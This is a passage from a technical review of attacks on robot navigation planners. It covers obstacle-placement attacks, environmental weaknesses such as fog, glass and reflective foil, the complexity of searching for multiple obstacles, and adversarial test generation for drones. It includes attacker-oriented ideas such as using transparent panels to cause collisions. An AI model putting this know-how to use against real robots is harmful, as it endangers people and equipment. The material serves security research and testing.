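The best-supported result is that the delay differed between the physical maps. It ranged from 1.75 to 86.08 percent across the three maps, although the robot, the planner and the method of attack were the same. Random variation could explain the delay on the turn map, but it is unlikely to explain the gap of almost 10 seconds between the turn and the tunnel. The difference came from the layout together with the start and goal chosen for it. The team did not try several tasks on the same map, so these effects cannot be separated.

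On the turn map, the obstacle delayed the robot by only a quarter of a second, although the brute-force search had chosen its position as the worst on the route. An obstacle of that size would apparently not have caused much of a detour anywhere on the route. The same delay from a randomly placed obstacle might only have meant that it was in a harmless place. A larger obstacle might have done more.

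Szvoren and colleagues attribute both the large delay in the tunnel and the incomplete diversion at the t-wall to a shortage of alternative routes. Both explanations can be right, because the tunnel had one much longer alternative and the t-wall had none. At the t-wall, an attacker who wanted to delay the robot without stopping it completely could not block the way through. For this kind of attacker, the best target is a route with a single, much longer alternative.

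Szvoren and colleagues conclude that an algorithm's robustness is "not solely an attribute of its design". The results on the different maps support their claim that the environment also matters. The experiments provide less evidence about the algorithm's role, because A* was the only global planner they tested. Any planner that returns the shortest route on the altered map would produce the same detour, so the tunnel result is no reason to prefer another shortest-path algorithm to A*. They call for more resilient planning algorithms, but such an algorithm would have to be run on the same maps under the same attack to measure how much of the delay it could avoid.

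They also name the size of the environment and the distance to the goal as crucial factors, but other conditions changed along with each. The large environment was the simulated one, with a different robot, and the distant goals were in different parts of the warehouse from the near ones.

### Earlier and later work

Szvoren and colleagues believe they were the first to study obstacles that an attacker adds along a planned path to delay a robot. The claim holds only if read narrowly, because Vie and colleagues had already attacked D* Lite by removing a single possible move, which raised the cost of the plan in 66.9 percent of their test cases. Szvoren and colleagues added measurements of actual arrival times, first on a simulated robot and then on a physical one. These measurements matter because a longer plan doesn't show how many seconds a robot with a local planner and a moving body will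 lose.

No other group appears to have published a replication by October 2026. Some later experiments have a similar set-up but a different purpose. In *Tuning ROS 2 for Energy-Efficient Navigation* (2026), a robot drives from its charging station to a shelf in one of two warehouses, along routes of about 6 and 18 metres. In some runs, obstacles appear after the robot has set off, placed to obstruct it without completely blocking the route. The experiment tests how cost-map settings affect energy use, so it does not include a search for the worst position. Adding a brute-force search and a random control in the same warehouses would make a reasonable replication.

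Sahak, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, studied robots whose way is blocked by people, chairs, bins or tubes. The blockages appear at random and clear after a while, so the robot must decide whether to wait or take another route. They simulated 100 runs of 1,000 trips each. A robot that always took another route averaged 265 seconds to reach its goal, while one that always waited averaged 218. A third robot replanned at once and treated every blocked passage as closed for the rest of the trip. It gradually ran out of routes and reached its goal within an hour on only 13 percent of trips.

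The delay therefore also depends on how the robot responds to a blockage, which Szvoren and colleagues did not vary. Waiting before replanning helps when a person is about to step aside, but if the attack software never removes a false obstacle, a robot that waits loses the waiting time as well as the time for the detour.

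## Which surroundings make a planner easy to disrupt?

Surroundings can help an attacker in two ways. The layout may offer few other routes, so that one obstacle causes a long detour or leaves no route at all, even if the robot's map is perfect. Fog, glass and shiny metal may also corrupt the sensor readings, so that the cost map no longer matches the scene, which can stop a robot even in an open hall.

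### A wall with two gaps

Suppose a long wall has two gaps 10 metres apart. The robot starts 5 metres in front of the first gap, and its goal is 5 metres behind it. If the robot is a point and the wall a thin line, the direct route is 10 metres long.

Now an obstacle closes the first gap. If it is in the map from the start, the robot drives diagonally to the second gap and then back to the goal. Each leg is √(5² + 10²), or about 11.2 metres, so the trip is 22.4 metres. If the obstacle enters the map only when the robot reaches the first gap, the robot has driven 5 metres. It then drives 10 metres along the wall and 11.2 metres to the goal, for a total of 26.2 metres. If the obstacle appears after the robot has passed through, the trip is still 10 metres.

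As in the earlier grid example, an obstacle that appears late can cause a longer detour than one in the map from the start. But the distance to the second gap matters more than the timing:

| Distance between the gaps | Obstacle in the map from the start | Obstacle appears as the robot reaches the first gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 10.8 m | 12.4 m |
| 10 m | 22.4 m | 26.2 m |
| 30 m | 60.8 m | 65.4 m |

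The number of routes through a building is therefore a poor measure of its vulnerability. A second door beside the first makes a single obstacle almost harmless, but one at the opposite end of a hall does not. In Szvoren and colleagues' physical tests, the tunnel resembles a wall with a distant second gap, and the t-wall resembles a wall with only one gap. An attacker with two obstacles could close both gaps in a two-gap wall. Finding the fewest obstacles that close every route is a minimum-cut problem.

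The task matters as well as the building. If the start and the goal are each 50 metres from the wall, the direct route is 100 metres. If the map shows the obstacle before the robot sets off, the robot heads straight for the second gap and drives 102 metres. The same obstacle therefore adds 124 percent to the short trip but only 2 percent to the long one. If the obstacle appears at the last moment, the long trip grows to 111 metres, so early warning helps a lot when the robot is still far away.

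### How wide the passage is

A robot 0.6 metres wide can't get past a box 0.9 metres wide in the centre of a corridor 2.0 metres wide, because the box leaves only 0.55 metres on each side. If the box is against a wall, it leaves 1.1 metres on the other side, and the robot can get through.

The attacker has to place the box fairly precisely, because moving it more than 5 centimetres off centre opens a gap wider than the robot. A cautious planner is easier to block. If it requires 0.7 metres of free width, the box can be almost 15 centimetres off centre and still block the corridor.

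In a corridor of width W, a centred box blocks a robot of width r if the box is wider than W − 2r. A box against the wall has to be wider than W − r. In the example, these limits are 0.8 and 1.4 metres. If the corridor is narrower than twice the robot's width, W − 2r is negative and even a thin pole in the middle blocks the way. Many doorways are that narrow. In a hall 4 metres wide, a centred box would have to be more than 2.8 metres wide. An attacker who can only place obstacles of limited size can therefore block narrow places much more easily than wide ones.

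### Why random sampling misses narrow passages

A* searches through neighbouring cells, so it will find a passage one cell wide as reliably as a wide one. A sampling-based planner, however, depends on where its random samples fall, and *A Novel Narrow Region Detector for Sampling-Based Planners' Efficiency* (2025) explains that few fall inside narrow passages because these occupy little of the map.

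Take a map 10 metres square, divided by a wall 1 metre thick with a gap 0.7 metres wide. The centre of a robot 0.6 metres wide has only 0.1 metres of sideways freedom in the gap. The strip of possible positions covers 0.1 of the map's 100 square metres, so on average one sample in 1,000 falls inside it. The chance that 1,000 samples all miss is about 37 percent, and with 3,000 samples it is still 5 percent. (A planner may also be lucky and connect two samples on opposite sides with a straight line through the gap.)

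An attacker could disrupt a planner by narrowing a gap without closing it. Narrowing the gap from 0.9 to 0.7 metres cuts the robot's room to move sideways from 0.3 to 0.1 metres, so the planner needs about three times as many samples to land in the strip where the robot fits, and it may run out of time.

Narrow passages get much harder to find as the number of dimensions grows. If a robot arm can pass through an opening only when each of its seven joints is within a particular tenth of its range, on average one random sample in 10 million will meet that condition. *Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2023), a comparative review, tested eight planners on six narrow-passage problems, from a disk moving through a slit to a snake-like robot with ten degrees of freedom in a twisted pipe. The tests involved no attacker. The best two planners, RRT-Connect and TRRT, solved three of the six almost every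 time, but none of the eight solved the pipe.

Planners can compensate by sampling more densely near obstacles or inside detected passages, two of the remedies listed in *Passage-traversing optimal path planning with sampling-based algorithms* (2025). Sampling only the passages would leave the rest of the map poorly covered, so the narrow-region detector also draws uniform samples.

### The BARN benchmark

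The Benchmark for Autonomous Robot Navigation, or BARN, is the best-known attempt to measure how layout affects a wheeled robot. In *Benchmarking Metric Ground Navigation*, Perille, Truong and colleagues (2020) generated 300 obstacle fields on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. They filled 15 to 30 percent of the cells at random, then smoothed each field two to four times. Each smoothing pass filled any cell with at least five filled neighbours and cleared any cell with at most one. They discarded fields with no open path.

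For each remaining field, they planned a route with A* and calculated five features along it: the distance to the nearest obstacle, the average visibility, the free width in the tightest direction, how much the route winds, and "dispersion", the number of times the surroundings switch between open and blocked in a full circle around the robot.

A simulated Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot, then crossed each field ten times. Half the trials used DWA, a local planner that scores a sample of possible speeds and turning rates and carries out the best. The other half used E-Band, which bends the route away from obstacles like an elastic band. The measure of difficulty was travel time per metre, with 30 seconds added for a failure. A small neural network learned to predict this time from the five features, with an error equivalent to about half a second on a 5-metre route.

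Perille and colleagues also built five new fields from cardboard boxes and ran 50 physical trials. Measured times rose almost one for one with predicted difficulty (a fitted slope of 0.96). The slope was 1.17 for DWA and 0.74 for E-Band, so the same increase in difficulty raised DWA's times more. Five fields is a small sample, and because the times include penalties, they don't separate slow trips from failed ones. Still, the results are decent evidence that a simple description of a layout can predict trouble, and that the amount depends partly on the planner.

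Difficulty in this sense differs from vulnerability to an obstacle attack. BARN treats high dispersion as a source of difficulty, because a local planner with many openings to choose from has more ways to go wrong. In the wall with two gaps, though, the extra opening limits the damage. None of the five features measures how long the second-best route would be. Running the brute-force search on all 300 fields, which are public, would show how vulnerable each one is.

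Recent navigation systems still fail on some of the 300 fields in simulation. *CeDR-Nav* (2026) describes a method that needs no stored map. The method reached the goal in 86.33 percent of trials and collided in 3.00 percent. In the remaining 10.67 percent it did neither, presumably because the robot got stuck or ran out of time. Another method, DRL-DCLP, reached the goal in 84.00 percent and collided in 6.67 percent.

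### The 2026 BARN Challenge

The fifth BARN Challenge, in June 2026, gives the latest results, which Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*, report. Seventeen teams entered the simulation round. A failed run scored zero, and a successful one scored

OT / AT

where AT is the actual travel time and OT is the time the trip would take at a constant top speed of 2 metres per second. The rules count AT as at least twice OT, so the highest possible score is 0.5. Each team's robot made ten runs in each of 50 new fields. The winning team, IN2BOT, averaged 0.4975, which means it can't have failed more than two of its 500 runs.

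The physical finals went very differently. The organisers built three courses from 200 cardboard boxes, each with an obvious passage that left the robot a few centimetres of clearance. They counted each team's best three of five timed runs per course. IN2BOT succeeded in 7 of its 9 counted runs, and the other three teams in 5, 3 and 0. Before the timed runs, each team had to try each course without tuning its software, and only 1 of these 12 attempts succeeded. In all, 17 of the 72 attempts in the published results reached the goal.

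The tight courses don't explain the whole gap between simulation and the finals. Wireless interference kept the second-placed team from connecting to its robot for most of its session on the third course, and the courses were longer as well as tighter than in earlier years. Still, finding the route was easy on all three courses, and the difficulty was in steering along it. An attacker may therefore be able to disrupt a robot in a tight passage by making the passage slightly tighter, even if a good route remains on the cost map.

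### Where Nav2 fails in ordinary buildings

*RoboVAST* (Pasch, Wiest and colleagues, 2026) ran Nav2 more than 100,000 times on a simulated TurtleBot 4 in five indoor maps, with 20 runs of each configuration. Failures were most common at corners, in doorways and near walls, and rare in open areas and straight hallways. The number of routes through each place doesn't alone explain this pattern, because many successful routes ran through places with few failures.

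These places overlap with the narrow passages and corners that Szvoren and colleagues' search selected, which suggests that an attacker with only a floor plan could make a reasonable guess at where to place an obstacle.

The robot failed far more often when obstacles were added. It passed 98.12 percent of the runs without obstacles, which tested whether it kept close to an ideal route, but only 61.24 percent of the safety runs, many of which had cubes in or near its way. About 94 percent of the safety failures came from configurations that failed in all 20 runs. This repeatability is useful to an attacker who can rehearse in simulation.

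The 61.24 percent is the share of trips that met the safety rule, and a trip can break that rule without a collision. The rule sets a minimum distance from each cube's centre, based on the distance to its corners, so a robot that passed an 80-centimetre cube with 20 centimetres to spare on its flat side would fail.

Physical robots may fail for different reasons than simulated ones. *Human-like Navigation in a World Built for Humans* (2025) analysed why a robot that can read signs and ask people for directions failed to reach its goals. In simulation, the most frequent cause was trouble with Nav2's planner or controller, at 28.57 percent, especially in narrow hallways with obstacles. In the physical trials, none of the causes were of this kind, and a third were incorrect detections. The robot often mistook posters for signs or room labels. The percentages probably represent only a handful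 of cases, but they illustrate that a planner depends on what the sensors supply.

### Fog, dust and rain

A LiDAR, or laser scanner, measures distance by timing how long its light takes to return. The cost map usually marks the cell at that distance as occupied and the cells between it and the sensor as free. Light that bounces off a droplet near the sensor may therefore add a false obstacle to the map, and a window may be marked as free space if the light passes through it and returns from the wall behind.

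*FogDrive* (2026), a set of simulated driving data, models both the weakening of the light and the false returns. The light that comes back from an object at distance R falls in proportion to

exp(−2αR)

where α depends on the density of the fog and the factor 2 accounts for the journey there and back. If α is 0.05 per metre, fog leaves 37 percent of the light from an object 10 metres away and 14 percent from one 20 metres away. Where the reflection from the fog itself is stronger than what remains, the simulator replaces the object with a nearer point. Dense fog therefore produces a cluster of false points around the sensor and sharply reduces its range.

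Fog hardly affects radar, because radar's wavelength of about 4 millimetres is far larger than a fog droplet (0.001 to 0.04 millimetres).

Measurements on a small physical platform show milder effects. Chandra, Thareja and George (2026), in *AVD*, recorded 2,025 scans with a cheap LiDAR on a scaled-down prototype of a remote-controlled wheelchair and counted the valid distance readings in the 60-degree sector ahead. Water mist left 95.9 percent as many valid readings as clear air, airborne dust left 92.6 percent, and a thin film over the sensor's opening left 76.6 percent. Every scan still had at least some valid readings in that sector.

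These percentages are only descriptive, because the mix of objects and distances differed between conditions and there was only one sensor at one site. A reading could also count as valid but be wrong, such as a false return from a droplet. The test for nearby objects was positive in all 147 scans without a target, because walls and furniture were close enough to trigger it.

Smoke and dust can also affect localization. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) describes an underground robot that estimates its motion from LiDAR and switches to radar when the LiDAR becomes unreliable. Deciding when to switch is hard because the shape of a tunnel, the surface of its walls or the robot's motion can change the readings in similar ways. If the position estimate is wrong, the robot may put correctly measured walls in the wrong part of the map, perhaps across a doorway.

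The evidence for rain is weaker. *A Survey on LiDAR-based Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2025) lists rain, fog and dust as causes of disrupted measurements. *Polarisation multiplexing ring-cavity fibre laser for dual-comb generation* (2025), a work on laser design, notes that a LiDAR can report raindrops as objects, with more of them in heavier rain. Neither statement is a measurement of how much rain delays a robot.

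Pasch and colleagues come closer to measuring the effect on navigation, but they used artificial faults instead of weather, adding random noise to the simulated laser readings and deleting up to 15 percent of them. The localization error stayed within the limit in 82.80 percent of these runs. Only about a third of the failures came from configurations that failed all 20 times. Degraded readings thus caused less consistent failures than the obstacles did, although the two sets of runs had different pass criteria and some of the obstacle runs also had noisy sensors.

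### Glass, metal, grass and darkness

Glass is a particular danger because a laser beam may pass through the same window every time, so repeated scans won't necessarily reveal it. *GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines camera images with LiDAR to reconstruct the missing panes. In tests in nine buildings over 2.1 kilometres of driving, the version with a panoramic camera recovered 85 percent of the glass. The paper also measures the opposite error, because a pane in the wrong place is a false obstacle that blocks an open route.

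Robots that rely only on cameras also have trouble with glass. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) grouped the collisions of a camera-guided robot in a simulated office. Some groups involved glass doors, featureless walls, thin protruding objects and narrow gaps that the robot had misjudged.

Shiny surfaces scatter or deflect the beam. In Chandra and colleagues' tests, scans of crinkled foil had only 63.9 percent as many valid readings as scans with no target, the lowest figure for any object. The effect varies widely between reflective surfaces, as a panel designed to send light back towards its source still gave 90.1 percent. *VL-Explore* (2025) reports a similar failure in ordinary use, in which a robot got jammed against a reflective metal tank that neither its camera system nor its LiDAR had detected. This was one of three failures in 60 physical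 trials.

Vegetation can hide an obstacle completely. *Mapless, Stabilizing, and Anti-Stuck Flipper Control for Articulated Tracked Robots* (2026) describes a log in tall grass. The LiDAR measured the top of the grass, so the log was missing from the height map. A controller that relied on the map treated the gap in the grass above the log as a drop, lowered the robot's front flippers and wedged them under the log. A controller that did not use the map drove over the log.

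Darkness affects cameras much more than LiDAR, which supplies its own light. A robot that builds its cost map from laser readings can in principle plan in an unlit corridor, but it may lose the camera images that would reveal a glass door. Chandra and colleagues did not test darkness.

### Which of these effects could an attacker use?

Some of these conditions would be easy to reproduce. Anyone can put foil or a transparent panel in a corridor, and someone with brief access to the robot can cover its sensor. Artificial fog is also practical indoors. *Saranga* (2026) used two fog machines to fill an obstacle course until cameras could see less than 0.75 metres, in order to test a palm-sized drone that navigates by ultrasound. An attacker could also wait for rain, when a false obstacle might go unnoticed among the false returns it causes.

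To delay a robot, an attacker needs a false obstacle in a particular place, and it is hard to control where fog or foil produces errors. Glass is more predictable. A transparent panel across a doorway could block the robot while the map still shows the doorway as open, so an attacker could use one to cause a collision or leave the robot stuck. A system that reconstructs glass would make this attack harder. An attacker might also be able to trick such a system into adding a pane that isn't there by using an object that resembles a window, though this is speculation.

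The experiments described here on fog, dust, glass, foil and grass all model these conditions as accidental. Chandra and colleagues averaged their foil result over many scans, but an attacker would look for the position and angle that removed the most readings, so the loss under attack could be considerably larger than 36 percent.

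## What changes when the attacker may place several obstacles?

With two obstacles, an attacker can block both the shortest route and the best detour. This may delay the robot much more than a single obstacle would, but the best positions for the obstacles are much harder to find.

### How the search grows

Brute force needs p + 1 planner calls to place one obstacle on a route of p steps. For two obstacles, Vie and colleagues count p(p − 1) + 1 calls, one for the original plan and one for each ordered pair of steps. If both obstacles are in the map before the robot starts, their order makes no difference, so the attacker needs to test only half as many pairs. Placing k obstacles takes on the order of p to the power k calls.

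On the 600-cell route from the earlier example, with 20 milliseconds per run of A*, the search soon takes too long:

| Obstacles | Combinations on the original route | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 12 seconds |
| 2 | 179,700 | 1 hour |
| 3 | 35,820,200 | 8 days |

Even this search can miss the best pair, because it places both obstacles on the original route. In the seven-by-five grid used earlier, an attacker could fill all five cells between start and goal, and the robot would still arrive in 10 steps through the opening in row 4. A single obstacle at (3,2) has the same effect. Obstacles at (3,2) and (3,4) leave no route, but the search never tests (3,4) because it is not on the original route.

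An exact search for two obstacles has to replan after placing each first obstacle, then test the second on every cell of the replacement route and no others. If the original route has p cells and each replacement has about q, the search takes roughly 1 + p + pq calls. With 600 cells on every route, that is 360,601 calls, or about two hours. The actual number would be higher because replacement routes are usually longer than the original.

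### Why adding obstacles one at a time can fail

A greedy search is much faster. It finds the best single obstacle, leaves it in the map, replans, and then finds the best next one, so two obstacles take about twice as long as one.

Suppose three separate routes of length 10, 10 and 30 lead to the goal. Blocking any one of them doesn't lengthen the robot's path, because at least one route of length 10 stays open, but blocking both short routes lengthens it by 20. The pseudo-code of Szvoren and colleagues stores an obstacle only if it makes the route longer, so it would store nothing in the first round.

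An attacker could get past this by always blocking the current route, even when this adds no distance. But suppose the robot first has to cross a hall, where a box forces it to swerve and adds 1 metre. The greedy search puts the first box in the hall because blocking only one of the short routes adds nothing, and it places the second box there for the same reason. Together the boxes add about 2 metres, whereas two boxes on the short routes would have added 20.

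For some problems, a greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least 63 percent of the best possible result. The guarantee requires diminishing returns, meaning an item never adds more when it is added later. The floor area covered by a set of rugs has this property, but the delay caused by a set of obstacles does not. In the three-route example, the first obstacle adds no delay, and the second adds 20 only because the first is already in place.

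### Cutting off the goal and causing the longest delay

An attacker can stop the robot completely by blocking every route to the goal, and the smallest set of obstacles that does this is a minimum cut. If each obstacle occupies one cell, the size of the minimum cut equals the largest number of routes that share no cell except the start and the goal. The attacker needs a separate obstacle for each of these routes, and Menger's theorem shows that no more are necessary. The attacker needs two obstacles in the seven-by-five grid and three in the three-route example.

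The standard algorithm treats the map as a network of pipes in which each free cell can carry one unit of flow. It sends as much flow as possible from start to goal, after which some of the full cells form a minimum cut. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the graph, so it is practical for a floor plan. Vie and colleagues point out that it is impractical for planning problems in general, because the number of possible states can grow exponentially with the length of the problem description. The minimum cut may also contain more cells than the attack budget allows.

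Measuring a cut in cells can overstate the number of objects an attacker needs. A 90-centimetre doorway is 18 cells wide on a 5-centimetre grid, but one box can close it. To count boxes, the attacker would have to treat each doorway as a single link between two rooms.

The attacker can find the fewest obstacles needed to lengthen the route by any amount by running the same algorithm on a graph that contains only the shortest routes. In the three-route example, that number is two.

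Finding the k obstacles that cause the longest delay is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Vie and colleagues prove the result for planning problems by starting from the most-vital-arcs problem, which Bar-Noy, Khuller and Schieber had already proved NP-hard. That problem is to choose k links to remove from a graph so that the shortest route becomes as long as possible.

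The proof turns any graph into a planning problem. Each node becomes a state, "the robot is at node i", and each link becomes an action with the same cost. Removing k actions then has the same effect as removing k links. A fast method for finding the k most damaging actions to remove would therefore solve the most-vital-arcs problem quickly for every graph.

The paper's abstract claims that finding an optimal change is NP-hard in "any search-based planning system", which is more than this proof shows. The proof covers the general problem, where the graph can have any shape and k can grow with it. For a fixed k, the exact search above is slow but takes polynomial time. For a single obstacle, the algorithm of Nardelli and colleagues takes about as long as one ordinary search. Floor plans are also much more restricted than general graphs, so the proof doesn't settle whether the problem is hard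 for warehouse maps.

### Network interdiction

Operations researchers call this problem network interdiction and have studied it since at least the 1970s. Fulkerson and Harding's *Maximizing the minimum source-sink path subject to a budget constraint* appeared in 1977. *The two player shortest path network interdiction problem* (2020) cites work on stopping nuclear smugglers.

The difficulty of the problem depends on whether the attacker has one budget for the whole network or a separate budget at each node. *Enhancing Network Resilience through Machine Learning-powered Graph Combinatorial Optimization* (2023) summarizes results by Khachiyan and colleagues on both versions. With a single total budget, the problem is NP-hard, and even approximating the answer within certain bounds is intractable. With a separate budget at each node, an efficient algorithm exists. For example, if the attacker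 can close one exit at every junction, the robot can rely only on the second-best exit from each, and an algorithm can work out the resulting distances backwards from the goal. With a total budget, closing an exit at one junction leaves less budget for the others, so the junctions can't be treated separately.

A traveller who tries to outwit the attacker also faces a computationally hard problem. *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information* (2018) studies an attacker who sees only part of the network and blocks links over several rounds. With two rounds, the traveller's problem is NP-hard even on networks where the attacker's problem is easy.

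### Patterns from small mazes

Vie and colleagues use a "window heuristic" to avoid the full search. They generated 500 random mazes of 15 by 15 cells, with walls in about a quarter of the cells, and used brute force to find the most damaging extra wall in each. They stored the 3-by-3 pattern around that wall in a table, unless the table already held the same pattern or a rotation of it.

In the pattern below, # is a wall and X is the cell to block:

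```
. # .
. X .
. # .
```

This is a passage one cell wide, like the one at (3,2) in the seven-by-five grid.

During the attack, a robot runs D* Lite in a new maze. Whenever it moves, the attacker predicts its next cell, normally by choosing the neighbouring cell with the smallest estimated distance to the goal. If the surroundings of that cell match a pattern in the table, the attacker puts a wall there and the robot replans. The attacker repeats this until the budget runs out, aiming the second wall at the robot's new route.

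The attacker runs no planner at this stage, so the method also works in large mazes. Vie and colleagues report that the success rate stayed constant as the mazes grew. But a 3-by-3 pattern doesn't show how far away the next opening is, which largely determines the length of the detour.

The table gives the results for three levels of knowledge. A success is a maze in which the robot's route became longer or disappeared.

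| What the attacker knows about the planner | Success, one wall | Success, two walls | Mean extra steps, one wall | Mean extra steps, two walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance estimate and next step | 66.86% | 82.65% | 2.48 | 4.62 |
| Distance estimate only | 57.53% | 79.73% | 2.27 | 4.44 |
| Neither (black box) | 60.41% | 82.75% | 2.53 | 5.48 |

The detours are short, given that opposite corners of a 15-by-15 maze are at least 28 steps apart. One wall fails in many mazes because there is a second route of the same length, as in the three-route example. Adding a second wall raises the success rate by 16 to 22 percentage points.

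Elsewhere in the paper, Vie and colleagues give different black-box figures, 56.52 percent for one wall and 78.98 percent for two. The black-box attacker does worst if the lower pair of figures is right, as one would expect. If the higher pair is right, this attacker does better than one who knows the planner's distance estimate and, with two walls, slightly better than one who also knows the robot's next step.

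The attackers also used different tables of patterns, which makes the comparison less reliable. The black-box attacker's table had 45 common patterns, while the other two used 231, including rare ones, so a better table could have made up for the black-box attacker's missing knowledge. Both pairs of figures still support the more modest finding that the attack works without knowledge of the planner. In a maze, the robot usually has only two or three next moves, so the attacker can often guess correctly.

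It is less clear how much the patterns contribute. If rotations count as the same pattern, there are 70 ways to arrange walls around a free centre cell, so a table of 231 patterns must either keep some rotations separate or record something else, such as the edge of the maze. A table this full may match almost any surroundings, in which case much of the effect could come from just putting a wall in front of the robot. Vie and colleagues don't report a test of that simpler attack.

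### When removing actions improves the plan

Vie and colleagues also attacked Fast Downward, a general-purpose planner that finds sequences of actions, such as loading cargo and flying it to another airport. Each pattern in these tests was a sequence of four states linked by three actions, and the attacker removed the last action before planning began. The attacker didn't know how Fast Downward worked and used a simpler planner to guess which states Fast Downward would examine.

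When the attacker could remove up to four actions, the attack succeeded in 70.59 percent of tasks in Tetris, 75 percent in Hiking, 85.71 percent in Barman and 95 percent in Floortile, which are all standard sets of test problems. Removing one action made every task unsolvable in Openstacks, which concerns production scheduling, and removing two did the same in Airport, which models ground traffic at Munich Airport.

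The attack was least effective in Data-network, where servers process and exchange data. The paper gives the success rate as 41.67 percent in one place and 58.32 percent in another. These add up to 99.99, so one of them is probably the failure rate. Vie and colleagues attribute the low rate to the tasks dividing into independent parts. If the attacker disrupts one of two package deliveries, the planner only has to find a new plan for that package.

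Removing six actions lowered the average plan cost in Data-network by 7 units. This can happen because Fast Downward, with the settings used here, doesn't guarantee the lowest-cost plan. A missing action can force it to examine states it had skipped, and some of these may lead to a better plan.

The average increase for Data-network also varies erratically, from 72.83 with five removed actions to 146.08 with eight. These averages probably come from very few tasks, since 41.67 percent is 5 out of 12. In all the test sets, the averages exclude tasks that became unsolvable, so a stronger attack can appear weaker. In Hiking, the average increase fell from 2.2 with one removed action to 1.05 with three, perhaps because the most vulnerable tasks were no longer counted.

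### Searching for layouts that endanger a drone

Graph-based methods need a map and a fast planner. A drone that avoids obstacles by camera reacts to what it sees in flight, so the attacker has to simulate each layout to learn how the drone will respond. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (Shrinah and Eder, 2025) reports that one realistic simulation can take several minutes. Two boxes, each with five adjustable measurements, have 10 billion possible layouts even if each measurement takes only ten values. At three minutes per layout, testing them all would take about 57,000 years.

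Search-based test generation tries a small number of layouts and uses the results to choose the next ones. An evolutionary version keeps the layouts that brought the drone closest to an obstacle, changes them slightly and tests them again. The Search-Based and Fuzz Testing workshop (SBFT) has held a competition for programs that generate such tests since 2024.

Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues (2024), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*, describe the first edition. The drone flew with PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, and its obstacle-avoidance module. Each program could run 200 simulations per mission and place up to four boxes, all taller than the drone's flight height. A safe route had to remain, so walling the drone in didn't count. A test succeeded if the drone came within 1.5 metres of a box, and its score was

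10 × points / (n² × t)

where n is the number of boxes and t is the flight time in minutes. A distance below 25 centimetres earned 5 points, one below 1 metre earned 2, and one below 1.5 metres earned 1. Four boxes therefore scored only a quarter as much as two that brought the drone equally close in the same time.

WOGAN-UAV, which trained a neural network to generate layouts, won with 53.69 points. TUMB scored 52.00 with a tree search in which each new level added a box, so it could build on earlier choices or go back and change them. AmbieGen evolved its layouts and used the length of a route from RRT*, a sampling-based planner, as a quick estimate of difficulty. It came fifth with 18.47 points. The organisers' baseline, a greedy search called Surrealist, scored 9.67.

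The third edition took place in 2026, jointly with the software-testing conference ICST. In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) recalculated the results for the three missions shared by all editions and added their own program. The simulator checked up to 20 layouts per program and mission. Half of the ranking depended on how dangerous the layouts were, and the other half on how much the layouts and the resulting flights varied.

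| Program | Layouts confirmed as dangerous | Combined rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 43 of 56 | 5.50 |
| Shrinah and colleagues' program | 58 of 60 | 6.50 |
| TLQD | 21 of 60 | 8.25 |
| Surrealist | 21 of 53 | 9.75 |

This is not the official ranking. The organisers' *UAV Testing Competition 2026* (2026) used four missions, and ICST's *UAV Testing Competition* announced separate rankings for the two venues.

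Shrinah and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how close the drone would come to two boxes. Their program generates random layouts, keeps a varied set that the network predicts to be dangerous, and simulates only these. Of 900 simulations, 375 (42 percent) confirmed a dangerous layout, compared with about 10 percent for the random generator alone. But the 900 don't include the 2,716 simulations used to train and validate the network, so the method saves time only if the attacker can reuse the network on enough missions.

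Reuse also made the network less accurate. It learned from a single straight flight, and the program rotates and shifts each new mission to match that flight. The typical prediction error was 0.50 metres on the original flight but 0.71 to 1.46 metres on the competition missions. The highest of these is almost as large as the 1.5-metre danger limit. Shrinah and colleagues attribute this to missions that cross the obstacle area more than once, since a box meant for one stretch of the flight can also affect another.

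Their layouts were the most varied of the four programs on every mission, but the resulting flights ranked only third or fourth for variety. Many different arrangements of boxes led to nearly the same flight. A count of dangerous layouts can therefore exaggerate how many separate weaknesses a planner has.

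## Why can one moving obstacle defeat a planner based on optimization?

A moving obstacle can react every time the robot replans, unlike the boxes in the drone competitions, which stay where the attacker puts them. In 2020, Vemprala and Kapoor simulated one drone interfering with another in this way. On a crowded map, the target drone's success rate fell from 98 percent to 10 percent. In those trials, the attacker never collided with the target, which instead hit obstacles already on the map.

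Vemprala and Kapoor say that a well-placed attacker defeats the planner by making its optimization problem harder to solve. This can happen, but their experiments don't rule out a simpler explanation, that the attacker crowds the target into the obstacles.

### The cost function

The cost function that an optimization-based planner minimizes can be written as

f(x, a) = w₁ J₁(x) + w₂ J₂(x, a)

where x is the trajectory, a is the positions of the obstacles, J₁ is the smoothness term, J₂ is the collision term, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. The planner can change only x, while an attacker who moves an obstacle changes a.

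Vemprala and Kapoor attacked two drone planners, Loco and Fast. *Robust and Efficient Quadrotor Trajectory Generation for Fast Autonomous Flight* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2019) describes how Fast finds a rough route with a search similar to A*, then turns it into a curve controlled by a chain of points. The smoothness term treats neighbouring points as if springs joined them, and is zero when the points are evenly spaced along a straight line. The collision term pushes each point away from its nearest obstacle. These terms are penalties, not strict limits, so the planner may accept less clearance in exchange for a smoother curve.

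### The Hessian and its condition number

The Hessian is the matrix of the cost function's second derivatives, which describe how sharply the cost curves in each direction. Its largest and smallest eigenvalues are the curvatures in the directions where the cost curves most and least. The condition number κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. The cost is shaped like a round bowl when κ is 1, and like a narrow valley with steep sides and an almost flat floor when κ is large.

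Gradient descent, the simplest optimization method, repeatedly moves downhill in proportion to the slope. In a narrow valley, its steps have to be short enough not to overshoot the steep sides, so it makes slow progress along the floor. The lecture notes *Convex Quadratics I* work this out for a quadratic cost. A step of size η multiplies the error in a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. With the best fixed step size, the error shrinks in the worst case by a factor of

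(κ − 1) / (κ + 1)

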